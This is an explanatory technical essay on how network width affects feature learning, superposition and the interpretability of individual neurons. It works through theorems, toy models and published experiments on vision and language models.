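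If the hypothesis holds, larger models should also be more regular. Networks trained with the same recipe would approach the same limit as they get wider, so the differences between training runs, or between neighbouring widths, would shrink. A researcher who had worked out how one wide model does a task could expect the description to hold for the next. However, the limit may have several solutions, such as sorting fruit by colour or by shape, and extra width would not make every run reach the same one. Regular networks are also not necessarily readable, since wide networks in the kernel limit are very much alike even though their hidden neurons have learned nothing.

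### Which tasks wide and narrow networks can learn

In the theorem of Vaintrob and Hänni that infinite width hardly changes which tasks a feature-learning network can learn, the inputs are strings of d bits, each +1 or −1, and the target y assigns each string a number between −1 and 1. The difficulty s of a target is its reduced entropy:

s(y, ε) = limit as N → ∞ of −(1/N) log P(error ≤ ε)

P is the probability that a network of width N with random weights has a mean squared error of at most ε. Suppose this probability is e⁻²⁰, or about two in a billion, for a network with 10 neurons per layer, and e⁻⁴⁰ for one with 20. The wider network is far less likely to succeed, but −ln P divided by N is 2 in both cases. If this ratio stays at 2 as the width grows, the reduced entropy is 2. (The exact definition uses an upper limit, in case the ratio does not converge.)

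Every target has a finite reduced entropy, because a large enough network can memorize the answers for all 2^d strings. But with 100 bits there are about 10³⁰ strings, so memorizing them is hopeless in practice. Computer scientists usually count a task as feasible if its cost grows polynomially, for example as d² or d³, and not exponentially. For a family of targets, one for each d, and networks of a fixed depth, the theorem makes four statements equivalent:

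- An infinitely wide network learns the target from polynomially many examples.
- A network of some polynomial width learns it from polynomially many examples.
- Some network of polynomial width, with weights of polynomial size, computes the target almost exactly.
- The reduced entropy grows polynomially.

The third statement requires only that a suitable small network exists, and this is enough for an infinitely wide network to learn the target from examples. Small networks can compute the parity of many bits, so the feature-learning limit can learn parity, whereas a fixed kernel needs an infeasible number of examples. The theorem also implies that an infinitely wide network cannot learn, from a feasible amount of data, anything that a moderately sized network could not compute.

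### Cloning and subsampling

To get from a narrow network to a wide one, the proof clones neurons. Take a network with two neurons in each hidden layer. In this parameterization, a neuron beyond the first hidden layer adds up its weighted inputs and divides by the square root of the width. Suppose the first layer's activations are 1 and 0.5, and a neuron in the second layer has weights 2 and 1. It receives

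(2 × 1 + 1 × 0.5)/√2 = 2.5/√2 ≈ 1.77

Now make four copies of every neuron, so that each layer has eight, and divide the weights between hidden layers by √4 = 2. Each copy of the second-layer neuron has four weights of 1 and four of 0.5, and receives

(4 × 1 × 1 + 4 × 0.5 × 0.5)/√8 = 5/√8 ≈ 1.77

The copies therefore have the same activation as the original. The network's output is an average over the last hidden layer, so repeating each neuron four times doesn't change the output. The squared incoming weights add up to 5 for both the original (2² + 1²) and each copy (4 × 1² + 4 × 0.5²), so the Gaussian prior on the weights penalizes each copy as much as the original.

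Random weights would never match these values exactly, so the proof allows near-copies. The four neurons in a group have almost the same activation, so only their average weight into the next neuron matters. Each second-layer neuron has eight incoming weights, but only two averages have to be close to their intended values, and the weights can otherwise vary randomly. With a thousand copies instead of four, the neuron has 2,000 incoming weights but still only two constrained averages. Because the number of constraints per neuron does not grow with width, a target that a small network can compute has a small reduced entropy.

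The reverse step, subsampling, keeps a random sample of the wide network's neurons. In the simplest case, the network has one hidden layer and its output is the average of the neurons' contributions, each between −1 and 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages, the mean over M sampled neurons differs from the true mean by more than δ on any one input with probability at most 2e^(−Mδ²/2). For 100-bit strings, 15,000 neurons keep the error below 0.1 on all 10³⁰ strings at once with over 99% probability. This number is small because it grows only with the logarithm of the number of strings.

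Deep networks are harder because each sampled neuron takes its input from a layer that is itself a sample. Vaintrob and Hänni keep the learned part of each sampled neuron, replace the rest with fresh noise, and bound how the errors build up from layer to layer. The small network agrees closely with the infinite one on every input, not just on average. They also use this agreement to prove that the infinite network generalizes. A polynomial number of examples is enough to estimate the true error of every small network of a given size at once, so an infinite network that closely matches one of them everywhere cannot do well on its training examples and badly on new ones.

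The theorem's conditions are restrictive. "Learning" here means drawing weights from a Bayesian posterior, and gradient descent may give different results. For example, the theorem implies that the Bayesian network learns parity, but gradient descent can fail to learn it. The inputs are uniformly random bit strings, which are very unlike text or photos, and activations must be bounded. The theorem compares polynomial width with infinite width, and a companion paper covers the widths in between.

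Depth is the most serious restriction for current models, because the exponents in the bounds grow in proportion to the number of layers. If the required width for a 100-bit task were 100 raised to the number of layers, it would be 10,000 neurons for two layers and 10²⁰ for ten. Language models have dozens of layers, so bounds of this kind are too large to be useful for them.

### The same function by another route

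Two networks can learn the same function and compute it differently. Suppose the task is to tell whether the number of −1s among four bits is even. One network might compare bit 1 with bit 2 and bit 3 with bit 4, then combine the results. Another might count the −1s and check whether the count is even. They give the same answer on all 16 strings, but only the first has a neuron for "bits 1 and 2 differ", so a researcher who had reverse-engineered one network would have the wrong description of the other.

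The equivalence of learnability is about functions, but the subsampling proof also bears on mechanisms. The small network constructed in the proof reuses the learned part of the large network's neurons. Vaintrob and Hänni conclude that mechanisms in the mean-field equations are not artifacts of having infinitely many neurons, since a network of polynomial width can make the same predictions. The proof does not show that a narrow network trained on its own would learn the same mechanism. The mechanisms do match for modular addition, where theorists derived from the mean-field equations the same waves that researchers had found in ordinary trained networks. For most tasks, nobody has made this comparison.

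### Networks of different widths in practice

In *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales* (2023), Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues ran the most direct early test of the feature-learning limit on realistic tasks. They trained networks of increasing width under muP, mostly on data that did not repeat, and used the widest network as a stand-in for the infinite one. Width means the number of channels per layer in image networks and the size of the residual stream in transformers.

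| Task | Training | Width at which networks nearly agreed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-5M, small images | One pass through 5 million images | 128 |
| ImageNet, larger photos | Four passes, with heavily altered copies of the photos | About 512 |
| Wikitext-103, text from Wikipedia | One pass | About 4,000 |

These widths were realistic even then, since GPT-3, from 2020, had a width of 12,288. Vyas and colleagues found that, like the loss, the scores networks gave to the correct answer on individual test images or hidden words converged as width increased. So did the activation kernels and the transformers' attention matrices, which record how much each token draws on each earlier one. The sharpness of the loss, its steepest curvature as the weights change, followed a similar path during training at different widths. Networks in the neural tangent parameterization did not show the same consistency.

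The most relevant measurement for interpretability was the distribution of the total input each neuron receives. Before training it was a bell curve, as the theory predicts. After training on CIFAR-5M, it had shifted and was no longer a bell curve, but it had almost the same shape at every width, so the neurons had changed consistently across the population. In the transformer, the distribution was still close to a bell curve after training, with a different mean and spread. That is consistent with a layer of mixed neurons with no separate clusters, but it doesn't establish one, because a histogram of these totals doesn't show which inputs produced them. Many groups of neurons with different roles could together produce the same curve.

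### Where agreement breaks down

On ImageNet and the language tasks, all but the narrowest networks followed the same loss curve at first, and then the narrower ones fell behind one after another. The width needed to match the limit therefore grows with the length of training. Vyas and colleagues point out that they tested the effect of increasing width with training time fixed. Developers normally train larger models for longer, so a wider model may not end training closer to its limit than a narrower one.

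The late differences were also not the small corrections that theory predicts. When Vyas and colleagues compared the final training losses on ImageNet and Wikitext-103 across widths, the results closely fitted the formula

loss = C × N^(−β) + D

D is the loss that an infinitely wide network would reach after the same amount of training. An expansion around the infinite-width limit predicts that the exponent β is 1 for every task, but the measured exponents differed between tasks and were far from 1. The good fit supports the existence of a limit, but theorists cannot describe these networks late in training by solving the infinite case and adding a correction proportional to 1/N. Halving the remaining gap between a network's loss and D takes twice the width if β is 1 and four times the width if β is 0.5.

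Repeating data caused further differences. When networks trained many times on the same 200,000 images from CIFAR-5M, the training loss still depended on width at the largest widths tested, although the test loss did not. When half the labels in a smaller dataset were random, averages over several narrow networks sometimes did better on test images than averages over several wide ones. This benefit of finite size does not refute the Discretization Hypothesis, because it appeared when networks could memorize wrong labels, and stopping training early might have achieved the same improvement.

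Some quantities settle at much smaller widths than the loss does. Simon and colleagues cite later work, from 2024 and 2025, on spectral statistics, which are computed from the eigenvalues of matrices that describe the network or its loss. Under muP, a few of these statistics stabilize quickly as width increases, and they approximately determine the best learning rate and similar settings. This would explain why a learning rate tuned on a narrow model can work on a wide one even though the wide model reaches a lower loss. It also means transferring a learning rate successfully is only weak evidence that the two models have the same features.

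### Why averaging narrow networks is not enough

Vyas and colleagues averaged the outputs of many narrow networks trained from different random starts. The average did better than one narrow network but worse than a single wide one. So noise from the random starts explains only part of the gap between narrow and wide networks, since averaging would have removed it.

This happens because finite width affects the neural tangent kernel in two ways. It adds a random fluctuation of about 1/√N, which differs between random initializations and averages out across them. It also adds a systematic shift of about 1/N, which all networks of width N share. In the harder tasks, the systematic part of the performance gap was much larger than the random part.

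Vyas and colleagues studied the shift in a simple lazy network, which learns each of the kernel's patterns at a rate set by that pattern's eigenvalue. The eigenvalues were nearly the same at all widths, but the patterns changed. In narrow networks, more of the target was made up of patterns that the network learns slowly.

For example, suppose a fast pattern has eigenvalue 1 and a slow one has eigenvalue 0.1. After training time t, the error on a pattern with eigenvalue λ is e^(−2λt) times its starting value. If 90% of the target lies on the fast pattern, the remaining error at t = 2 is 0.9 × 0.018 + 0.1 × 0.67 ≈ 0.08. If only 70% does, it is 0.7 × 0.018 + 0.3 × 0.67 ≈ 0.21. Averaging many networks with the 70% split doesn't reduce this error, since they are all slow on the same part of the task.

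The kernels of image networks trained on CIFAR-5M differed across widths in a similar way, though the effect on learning speed was small. In the simple networks, strong feature learning could also reduce the effect. A systematic shift is compatible with the Discretization Hypothesis, because a coarse grid also produces systematic errors. A weather model with large cells flattens every mountain range, and running it many times doesn't correct the error. Similarly, studying many small models may show what they have in common but not how a large one works.

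### Do different models converge?

The comparisons so far have involved networks with the same architecture and training data. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the much broader Platonic representation hypothesis, which says that models' internal representations become more alike as the models become more capable, even if one model learned from images and another from text. Under this hypothesis, the representations converge on a shared statistical model of the world. Researchers can test this by giving photos to an image model and their captions to a language model, then checking whether photos with similar representations in the image model have captions with similar representations in the language model.

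Simon and colleagues note that representations can converge through the law of large numbers alone. Suppose two layers have different random weights drawn from the same distribution. As the layers get wider, their activation kernels approach the same values, so the two representations become nearly identical. This happens even though neither layer has learned a feature, and no neuron in one needs to match a neuron in the other.

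This cannot explain why an image model would resemble a language model, because the two have different inputs and their neurons come from different distributions. For more general cases, Simon and colleagues cite evidence that the similarity comes from structure in the data.

How strong the similarity is depends on how one measures it. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that common measures rise with model size even when the representations are unrelated. One such measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), scores how well two activation kernels match, with 1 for a perfect match. When a layer has many dimensions and is tested on few inputs, chance correlations raise the score. For unrelated random activations that are equally strong in all directions, the score is about r/(1 + r), where r is the width divided by the number of inputs. In the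 paper's comparison, r ranged from 0.19 to 8, which would give chance scores from 0.16 to 0.89. Real activations are stronger in some directions than others, which usually makes the effect smaller.

Depth adds to the problem because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs of layers to compare, and two 48-layer models have 2,304, so deeper models have more chances of a high score.

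Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the captions so that they no longer matched the photos, and repeating the comparison many times. The threshold is the score that only 5% of shuffled comparisons exceed. It becomes 0 on the corrected scale, and a perfect match remains 1. Suppose two small models score 0.30 with a threshold of 0.10, and two large ones score 0.60 with a threshold of 0.49. The corrected scores are (0.30 − 0.10)/0.90 and (0.60 − 0.49)/0.51, which are both about 0.22, so the large models no longer have a clear advantage.

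They applied this to 204 pairs of image and language models, using 1,024 captioned photos. The table shows how strongly each similarity score correlated with the language model's capability.

| Measure | What it compares | Correlation before correction | Correlation after correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear CKA | The whole activation kernel | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | Overall shape, after the best rotation | 0.89 | 0.39 |
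| Mutual nearest neighbours | Which ten inputs are closest to each input | About 0.85 | About 0.85 |

The nearest-neighbour measure needed little correction, because unrelated models share only about 1% of neighbours by chance (10 out of 1,023), whatever their width. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which inputs are close together, but not on the overall geometry or even the distances between neighbours. They present the other result as a lack of evidence for global convergence, not proof against it.

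*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this comparison changes two things at once. The nearest-neighbour measure is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. The paper therefore adds a global measure that ignores exact distances. For each model, it connects all the inputs into the tree with the shortest total link length, then counts the links that two models' trees share. After the same correction, this overlap still generally rose with capability. When shared links also had to agree in length, the trend weakened for both the local and the global measure.

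This suggests that the important distinction is between relations and distances. If one model places a cat photo at distance 1 from a dog photo and 3 from a car photo, and another places it at 1 and 10, they agree that the cat is closer to the dog but not on how far it is from the car. However, the tree is partly a local measure, because a shortest tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour. Models that agree on nearest neighbours will therefore share many links for that reason alone.

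These findings are consistent with the infinite-width theories, which predict that kernels, including distances, converge for networks with the same architecture, data and training. A language model and an image model have different limits, and the theories don't require those limits to match. But the correction does make some of the earlier evidence less certain. Vyas and colleagues also used CKA to compare kernels across widths, and part of the rise they saw could come from width itself if they used few test inputs. This problem doesn't affect their finding that predictions on individual inputs converge.

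If two models both represent photos of cats as similar, it is reasonable to look for a cat feature in both. But the neighbours and distances among representations, like activation kernels, do not determine what individual neurons do, so researchers have to test separately whether neurons match across models.

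## What changes when features outnumber neurons

The standard infinite-width limits keep the task and the training data fixed as the width grows. If the data contain 50,000 features, a layer with 1,000 neurons must store them in superposition or leave most of them out, but a layer with a million neurons has 20 neurons per feature. Neurons also eventually outnumber features in van Meegen and Sompolinsky's limit, where the amount of data grows in proportion to width, because the number of classes stays the same. Neurons in these limits can still be polysemantic, but not because there are too few of them to represent each feature separately.

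Elhage and colleagues build this idea into their working definition of a feature as a property of the input that a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron to. In their picture, a network with superposition noisily simulates a larger network with a separate neuron for each feature. Widening the real network would bring it closer to the simulated one and make it more interpretable.

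Language models may never be wide enough to have a neuron for every feature. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, point out that these models represent more than 50,000 tokens, plus abstract concepts, in at most a few thousand dimensions. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) note in *Emergent Phases of Superposition* that researchers have extracted millions of feature directions from hidden layers. Wider models usually also get more data to learn features from, so whether widening helps depends on how fast the number of features grows compared with the width.

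### Two features in one dimension

Theorists study this crowding with the toy model of Elhage and colleagues. Its input x lists the strengths of F features, most of which are zero on any one input. The network compresses this list into N numbers and then tries to recover it:

h = Wx, y = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is the direction of one feature, and Wᵀh projects the hidden activations h onto each direction. Training adjusts W and the bias b to reduce the squared difference between y and x. A negative bias removes small false readings but also weakens true ones.

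*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case, with two features and one dimension. Each feature is independently present with probability p, and has strength 1 when present. The network stores the first feature as +1 and the second as −1, so h = x₁ − x₂. Reading the first as ReLU(h) and the second as ReLU(−h) is exactly right unless both are present, in which case h is 0 and both look absent. The expected squared error is 2p², compared with p for a network that stores only the first feature and always answers 0 for the second.

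Sharing the dimension is therefore better whenever p is below 1/2. If each feature is present 1% of the time, sharing gives an error of 0.0002 and dropping one feature gives 0.01, 50 times as much.

How well a researcher can read these features depends on the method. The best linear reading of h explains only half of the variance of each feature, however rare the features are, while the ReLU reading becomes nearly perfect as they get rarer. A linear probe can therefore understate how much of a feature the network can recover. No method can distinguish every combination of features from the hidden activations. If three features lie in a plane at 120 degrees to one another and are all present at equal strength, they cancel out and leave the same hidden activations as an empty input.

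### How interference depends on width

In layers with thousands of dimensions, averages over many features are more useful than exact arrangements. Suppose two random directions in N dimensions each have length 1. Rotating both together doesn't change their overlap, so we can let the first one point along the first axis. The overlap is then the first coordinate of the second direction. The squares of that direction's N coordinates add up to 1 and all have the same average, so the mean squared overlap is 1/N. A typical overlap is therefore 1/√N, or about 0.03 for N = 1,000 and 0.01 for N = 10,000.

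Now suppose that k features are active at strength 1, and a researcher projects the activations onto the direction of some other, inactive feature. The result should be zero, but it is the sum of k overlaps. These are equally likely to be positive or negative, so their variances add:

variance of interference ≈ k/N

The total number of features, F, does not appear in this formula, because inactive features contribute nothing. The table shows what happens when a layer becomes ten times as wide, first with k fixed and then with k growing in proportion to N. The last column assumes that the interference follows a bell curve.

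| Width N | Active features k | Variance of interference | Typical false reading | Inactive features with a reading above 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 50 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 1.3% |
| 10,000 | 50 | 0.005 | 0.07 | Less than one in a trillion |
| 10,000 | 500 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 1.3% |

If the narrow layer stores a million features, a researcher who counts every reading above 0.5 as a detection gets about 13,000 false detections on each input, along with the 50 real ones. In the wide layer with 50 active features, false detections practically disappear. With 500 active features, the wide layer produces false detections at the same rate as the narrow layer, and if it also stores ten times as many features, there are about 130,000 of them on each input.

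Arranging the directions more carefully would hardly reduce their mean squared overlap. By the Welch bound, this overlap is at least (F − N)/(N(F − 1)) for F directions in N dimensions. For a million features in 1,000 dimensions, this minimum is 0.000999, compared with 0.001 for random directions.

The variance describes the error on typical inputs, but some inputs produce larger errors. If all the overlaps had the same sign, 50 active features in 10,000 dimensions would produce an error of 50 × 0.01 = 0.5 instead of 0.07. Shi and colleagues review how wide a layer has to be for a researcher to recover every possible combination of k active features. For a single linear map, the required width grows almost as fast as k², so doubling the number of active features requires almost four times the width. For a method that searches for the smallest set of features that could explain the activations,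 the required width grows only as k log(F/k), so the same doubling requires about twice the width.

This arithmetic also assumes that features overlap only because there are too few dimensions. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from "structural interference", where features share dimensions because they are related. In its example, a network represents rock, paper and scissors as a triangle in one plane, and heads and tails as opposite ends of a separate axis. The directions for rock and paper have an overlap of −0.5, which reflects how the game works. Widening the layer need not remove this kind of overlap, so some overlap in a very wide model would not necessarily be a sign of crowding.

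### When a network drops features

A network can also avoid interference by leaving features out. Guo and colleagues trained the toy model on 10,000 equally common features, with about 50 active at a time, and varied the width. In narrow networks, the features split into two groups, one with directions of substantial length and the other with directions of near-zero length, although nothing in the data distinguished them. Wider networks represented more of the features, and above a critical width they represented all of them.

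Dropping a feature causes an error that depends on how often and how strongly the feature occurs, but not on the width. Storing it causes interference, which decreases as the layer gets wider. Guo and colleagues found that storing every feature becomes worthwhile at a width of k log(F/k), up to a constant factor, where k is the average number of active features.

The false detections in the table lead to the same formula. The share of inactive features with a reading above a threshold t is roughly exp(−t²N/(2k)). False detections are no more numerous than the k real ones if this share is about k/F, which requires

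N ≈ (2/t²) × k × ln(F/k)

For a million features, 50 of them active, and a threshold of 0.5, this comes to about 4,000 dimensions. So a simple threshold can pick out the features at roughly the same width at which storing them all becomes worthwhile.

Well below the critical width, nearly all of the loss comes from missing features, and the loss hardly depends on width. Well above it, the loss per active feature is proportional to (k/N) log(F/k). Doubling the width halves this loss if the features stay the same, but has no effect if F and k double as well.

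One consequence is that, even with a fixed set of features, superposition rises with width and then falls. The number of stored features per dimension was highest around the critical width. Below that width, a wider network stores so many additional features that crowding gets worse. Above it, there are no more features to add, so extra width reduces the crowding. Studies of small and large networks could therefore correctly reach opposite conclusions about how width affects superposition.

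When some features are more common than others, the network stores the common ones first and gives them more space. Storing every feature then takes a wider network. If a researcher fails to find a rare feature in a narrow model, the model may not represent it.

### The 1/N law in language models

Liu and colleagues used the same toy model to study how loss depends on width when some features are more frequent than others. They controlled the degree of superposition by changing the weight decay. Ordinary weight decay shrank the vectors for rare features to almost nothing. They call this weak superposition. When they replaced it with a term that pushed every vector towards length 1, the network stored all the features. They call this strong superposition.

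Under weak superposition, the loss was roughly proportional to the total frequency of the missing features. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to i^(−α), with α above 1, the loss falls with width N roughly as N^(−(α−1)). Under strong superposition, the loss fell as 1/N for a wide range of frequency distributions, because it came from squared overlaps, which average 1/N. When the frequencies were very uneven, with α above about 1.5, the loss fell faster, roughly as N^(−2(α−1)).

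At the same width, networks with stronger superposition had lower loss. Liu and colleagues suggest that developers could encourage superposition to improve the performance of small models. If they are right, developers who want better performance at a given width have an incentive to pack features more tightly.

They then examined four families of open language models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia, with about 100 million to 70 billion weights. They treated each token as a feature and looked at the output head, the matrix that turns the final residual stream into a score for every token. Each token has its own direction in this matrix. The mean squared overlap between these directions fell roughly as 1/N. Liu and colleagues also fitted the models' losses with the formula

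loss = C/N^a + constant

where the constant covers whatever does not depend on model size, such as the unpredictability of text. The fitted exponent a was 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the 1 that strong superposition predicts. The published scaling law for DeepMind's Chinchilla models implies a similar value, 0.88 ± 0.06.

The overlap measurements are good evidence that tokens are in superposition in the output head, but much weaker evidence about the layers before it. Developers fix the vocabulary size, so the number of features in the head doesn't automatically grow with the model. In earlier layers, a wider model may represent more concepts, and the directions of tokens don't show how much those concepts overlap.

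The exponent is also weak evidence about what causes the loss. In these model families, the deeper models are also wider. Liu and colleagues suppose that the loss has one part due to limited width and another due to limited processing in the layers, and they acknowledge that they don't know how the second part behaves. If that part shrank at a similar rate to the first, the fitted exponent would be about the same. Other theories predict a 1/N law without superposition, for example because a wider network averages away more random noise. When Vyas and colleagues changed only the width, they measured exponents far from 1. Shi and colleagues conclude that the mechanism behind the fit has not yet been established.

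Even if interference falls as 1/N, it may fall slowly as models grow, because developers also add layers. Liu and colleagues observe that scaling from 70 billion to 700 billion weights seems to have relied mainly on depth. In *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws*, Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained small language models with 152 combinations of size and shape, from 0.3 million to 50 million weights, and found that the best depth grew roughly as the number of weights to the power 0.46. Since the number of weights is approximately proportional to depth times N², the best width would grow as the number of weights to the power 0.27. On that trend, a model with 100 times as many weights would be about 8 times as deep but only 3.5 times as wide, and with k fixed, the variance of interference would fall by a factor of 3.5. But the models were tiny by current standards, and the trend is a descriptive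 fit for one training recipe.

### Features that share a neuron by accident

Neurons can be polysemantic even when there are enough of them for each feature to have its own. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte et al., 2024) traces one cause to the random initialization of the network. By chance, one neuron begins slightly better aligned with a feature than the others. If training penalizes activations in a way that favours using few neurons, this neuron's advantage grows until it alone represents the feature. But the same neuron might also begin as the best match for another feature. It could then come to respond to both dogs and aeroplanes, even though other neurons remain unused.

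With N neurons, the chance that two given features start out on the same neuron is 1/N. There are F(F − 1)/2 pairs of features, so

expected number of colliding pairs ≈ F²/(2N)

The table also gives the fraction of features that land on the same neuron as another feature, about 1 − e^(−F/N).

| Width N | Features F | Colliding pairs | Features in a collision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 500 | 63% |
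| 10,000 | 1,000 | 50 | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 63% |

A thousand neurons are enough to give a thousand features one each, but if features are assigned at random, it takes about 500,000 neurons to bring the average number of collisions below one. Widening the layer eventually makes collisions unlikely if the number of features stays fixed. If the number of features grows in proportion to width, the share of features that collide never falls, and the number of colliding pairs grows with the layer.

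When two features that share a neuron push it in the same direction, they interfere, and training separates them. When they push it in opposite directions, the ReLU at the output prevents interference, and they continue to share the neuron. Since the second case occurs half the time, Lecomte and colleagues expected about F²/(4N) polysemantic neurons after training. In experiments with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons, the count agreed well with this formula, which gives 64 polysemantic neurons at the smallest width and 4 at the largest. Each input contained only one feature, so sharing a neuron did no harm. If features often occurred together, training might separate these pairs too.

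A second explanation gives less reason to expect width to help. In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) trained a network with 16 hidden neurons to check whether an input satisfies at least one of eight conditions, each of which requires two particular bits to be on. Although the network had enough neurons to give each condition its own, it represented each condition with an overlapping group of neurons, and one neuron responded to four conditions. Adler and colleagues suggest that gradient descent is more likely to find a solution with overlapping groups because there are many more of these than solutions with dedicated neurons. Extra neurons would also increase the number of possible overlapping groups, so on this account a layer could stay polysemantic however wide it is.

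Although its neurons were polysemantic, the network's mechanism was short and easy to decode. Two bits in the same condition had similar patterns of weights into the hidden layer, apart from their signs. Adler and colleagues could almost always reconstruct all the conditions by matching each bit with the one whose pattern was most similar, if the network had trained on enough examples.

### More neurons with the same number of weights

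Widening a network normally adds weights as well as neurons, so it is hard to tell whether a wider network improves because its features are less crowded. In *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) added neurons without adding weights. They trained a small network, split each hidden neuron into two or four, and divided the original neuron's inputs among the new ones. They then removed the smallest weights to keep the total number of nonzero weights the same, and continued training.

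In one test, the network had to recognize whether any of eight four-bit conditions was true. With eight hidden neurons, it reached 78.7% accuracy. Splitting each neuron in two raised accuracy to 99.4% when the bits of each condition were kept together, and to 88.7% when the inputs were divided at random between the two new neurons. Two conditions can collide in a new neuron only if it receives all eight of their bits, which is unlikely after a random split. In a simplified analysis, Kong and colleagues estimate that doubling the neurons reduces the expected number of collisions by a factor of about 128.

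They also measured crowding directly, using the fraction of a dimension that each feature has to itself. This is 1 for a feature at right angles to all others and 2/5 for each of the five features in a pentagon. Splitting neurons increased the total of these fractions, and larger increases went with larger gains in accuracy.

The most relevant experiment used CIFAR-100, a set of photos in 100 classes. When Kong and colleagues kept the number of classes fixed and started from wider networks, splitting neurons helped less and less, as expected if those networks were already less crowded. When they increased the number of classes along with the width, the benefit remained much larger. The number of classes is only a rough proxy for the number of features, but the result fits the idea that crowding depends on the number of features per neuron rather than on width alone.

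The experiments do not show that ordinary widening has the same effect. In a control with the same number of neurons and weights, the new neurons could share inputs, and performance was generally worse than with separate inputs. The benefit therefore came from separating the inputs, which a standard wide layer does not do because it connects every neuron to every input. Kong and colleagues tested only small networks, none of them transformers, and they measured the overlap between weights, not whether people could understand the neurons.

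### Holding a ratio fixed

These results suggest studying limits in which the number of features grows with the width. The prediction then depends on how fast F and k grow.

| Growth of features with width N | Variance of interference, k/N | Features per neuron, F/N |
| --- | --- | --- |
| F and k both fixed | Falls as 1/N | Falls as 1/N |
| F grows as N, k fixed | Falls as 1/N | Constant |
| F and k both grow as N | Constant | Constant |
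| F grows as N², k fixed | Falls as 1/N | Grows as N |

When F grows as N² and k is fixed, making a layer ten times as wide cuts the variance of interference to a tenth but puts ten times as many features on each neuron. The wider network would therefore be easier to interpret by studying directions but harder to interpret by studying individual neurons.

Adler and colleagues found evidence that such ratios matter for performance too. They trained networks with 16, 32 and 64 hidden neurons on increasingly long lists of conditions. At each width, training errors began to build up once there were as many conditions as neurons. In an infinite-width limit with a fixed list of conditions, this failure would disappear because the network would eventually have more than enough neurons. It could remain if the number of conditions grew in proportion to the number of neurons.

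The ratio of weights to training examples can matter just as much. Sun and colleagues illustrate this with linear regression on noisy data, letting the number of weights and the number of examples go to infinity while their ratio γ stays fixed. When γ is close to 1, the expected error is about σ²/|γ − 1|, where σ² is the variance of the noise. At γ = 0.9 this is 10σ², and at γ = 0.99 it is 100σ². The model has just enough examples to determine its weights, so it fits the noise with very large weights. This peak would not appear if only one of the two numbers went to infinity and the other stayed fixed.

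Compute-optimal training of language models increases the data as N² at a fixed depth, which allows a rough estimate of how the number of features per neuron changes with width. If the number of features worth learning grows as the amount of data to the power β, then F grows as N^(2β), and the number of features per neuron stays constant when β is 1/2. Making a model ten times as wide would multiply its training data by 100. If β were 0.25, the number of features would roughly triple, and each neuron would have about a third as many. If β were 0.75, there would be about 32 times as many features and about three times as many per neuron. Infinite-width theory does not determine β or how many features are active at once.

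Shi and colleagues describe a result by Adler and Shavit that limits how many features a network can compute, as opposed to store, for certain families of logical tasks. To handle every task in such a family, a network of fixed depth and numerical precision, with N neurons per layer, can compute at most on the order of N²/log N features. This is because the weights must specify what to compute, and their number grows only as N². The limit still allows crowding to get worse as networks widen. Between widths of 1,000 and 10,000, the maximum number of features per neuron rises by a factor of about 7.5.

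## Evidence on single neurons as models grow

In theory, the share of readable neurons could rise, fall or stay the same as a network grows, depending on its parameterization, its activation function and how fast the number of features grows. The first studies to test this in trained networks found that neurons in larger networks were no more readable. More recent work has found many readable neurons in large models, but researchers disagree about whether these make up most of the network or a shrinking minority.

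### Human judges and nine vision models

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested whether larger networks have more readable neurons, using nine image models with 6.8 million to 89 million weights.

The study measured how well people could predict what activates a unit. In most of these networks, a unit is a channel, which applies the same detector across the whole image. Participants saw nine images that activated the unit strongly and nine that activated it weakly. They then picked which of two new images activated the unit more. Guessing gives a score of 50%. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers about 767 randomly chosen units.

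With real photos as examples, people were right about 80% of the time for all nine models. No model was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, the smallest and oldest, and the two newest designs were harder to interpret. Training on 400 million images instead of one million didn't help either. The most relevant comparison for infinite-width theory is between ResNet-50 and WideResNet-50, which has the same number of layers but wider ones. Zimmermann and colleagues found no practically relevant difference between any of the models, including these two.

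The feature-learning limit predicts a flat score if a wider layer has more neurons with the same mix of roles. But the test was not very sensitive. The largest model had only 13 times as many weights as the smallest, and most of the models also differed in design. The two new images were also the ones that activated the unit most and least in the whole dataset, so a unit that responds strongly to cats and more weakly to cars could pass even though it is polysemantic. When Zimmermann and colleagues chose less extreme images, scores fell sharply.

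Differences in design can easily hide an effect of size. In GoogLeNet, also called InceptionV1, almost none of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata later changed the architecture but kept the size and training data the same, and 99–100% of the last-layer neurons were then easy to interpret. A better test of size alone is to compare Cammarata's versions of the improved network, which span a 300-fold range of sizes. Cammarata judged them broadly legible at every size.

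### Automated descriptions in language models

Bills and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models*, replaced the human judges with GPT-4. GPT-4 read passages marked with a neuron's activations and wrote a short description of what the neuron responded to. It then predicted the neuron's activations on other passages using only that description. The score measured how well the predictions correlated with the real activations. Most neurons scored poorly, and scores were lower for larger models, possibly because later layers are harder to describe. Cammarata, who started the project, recalls that about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by the project's most generous measure.

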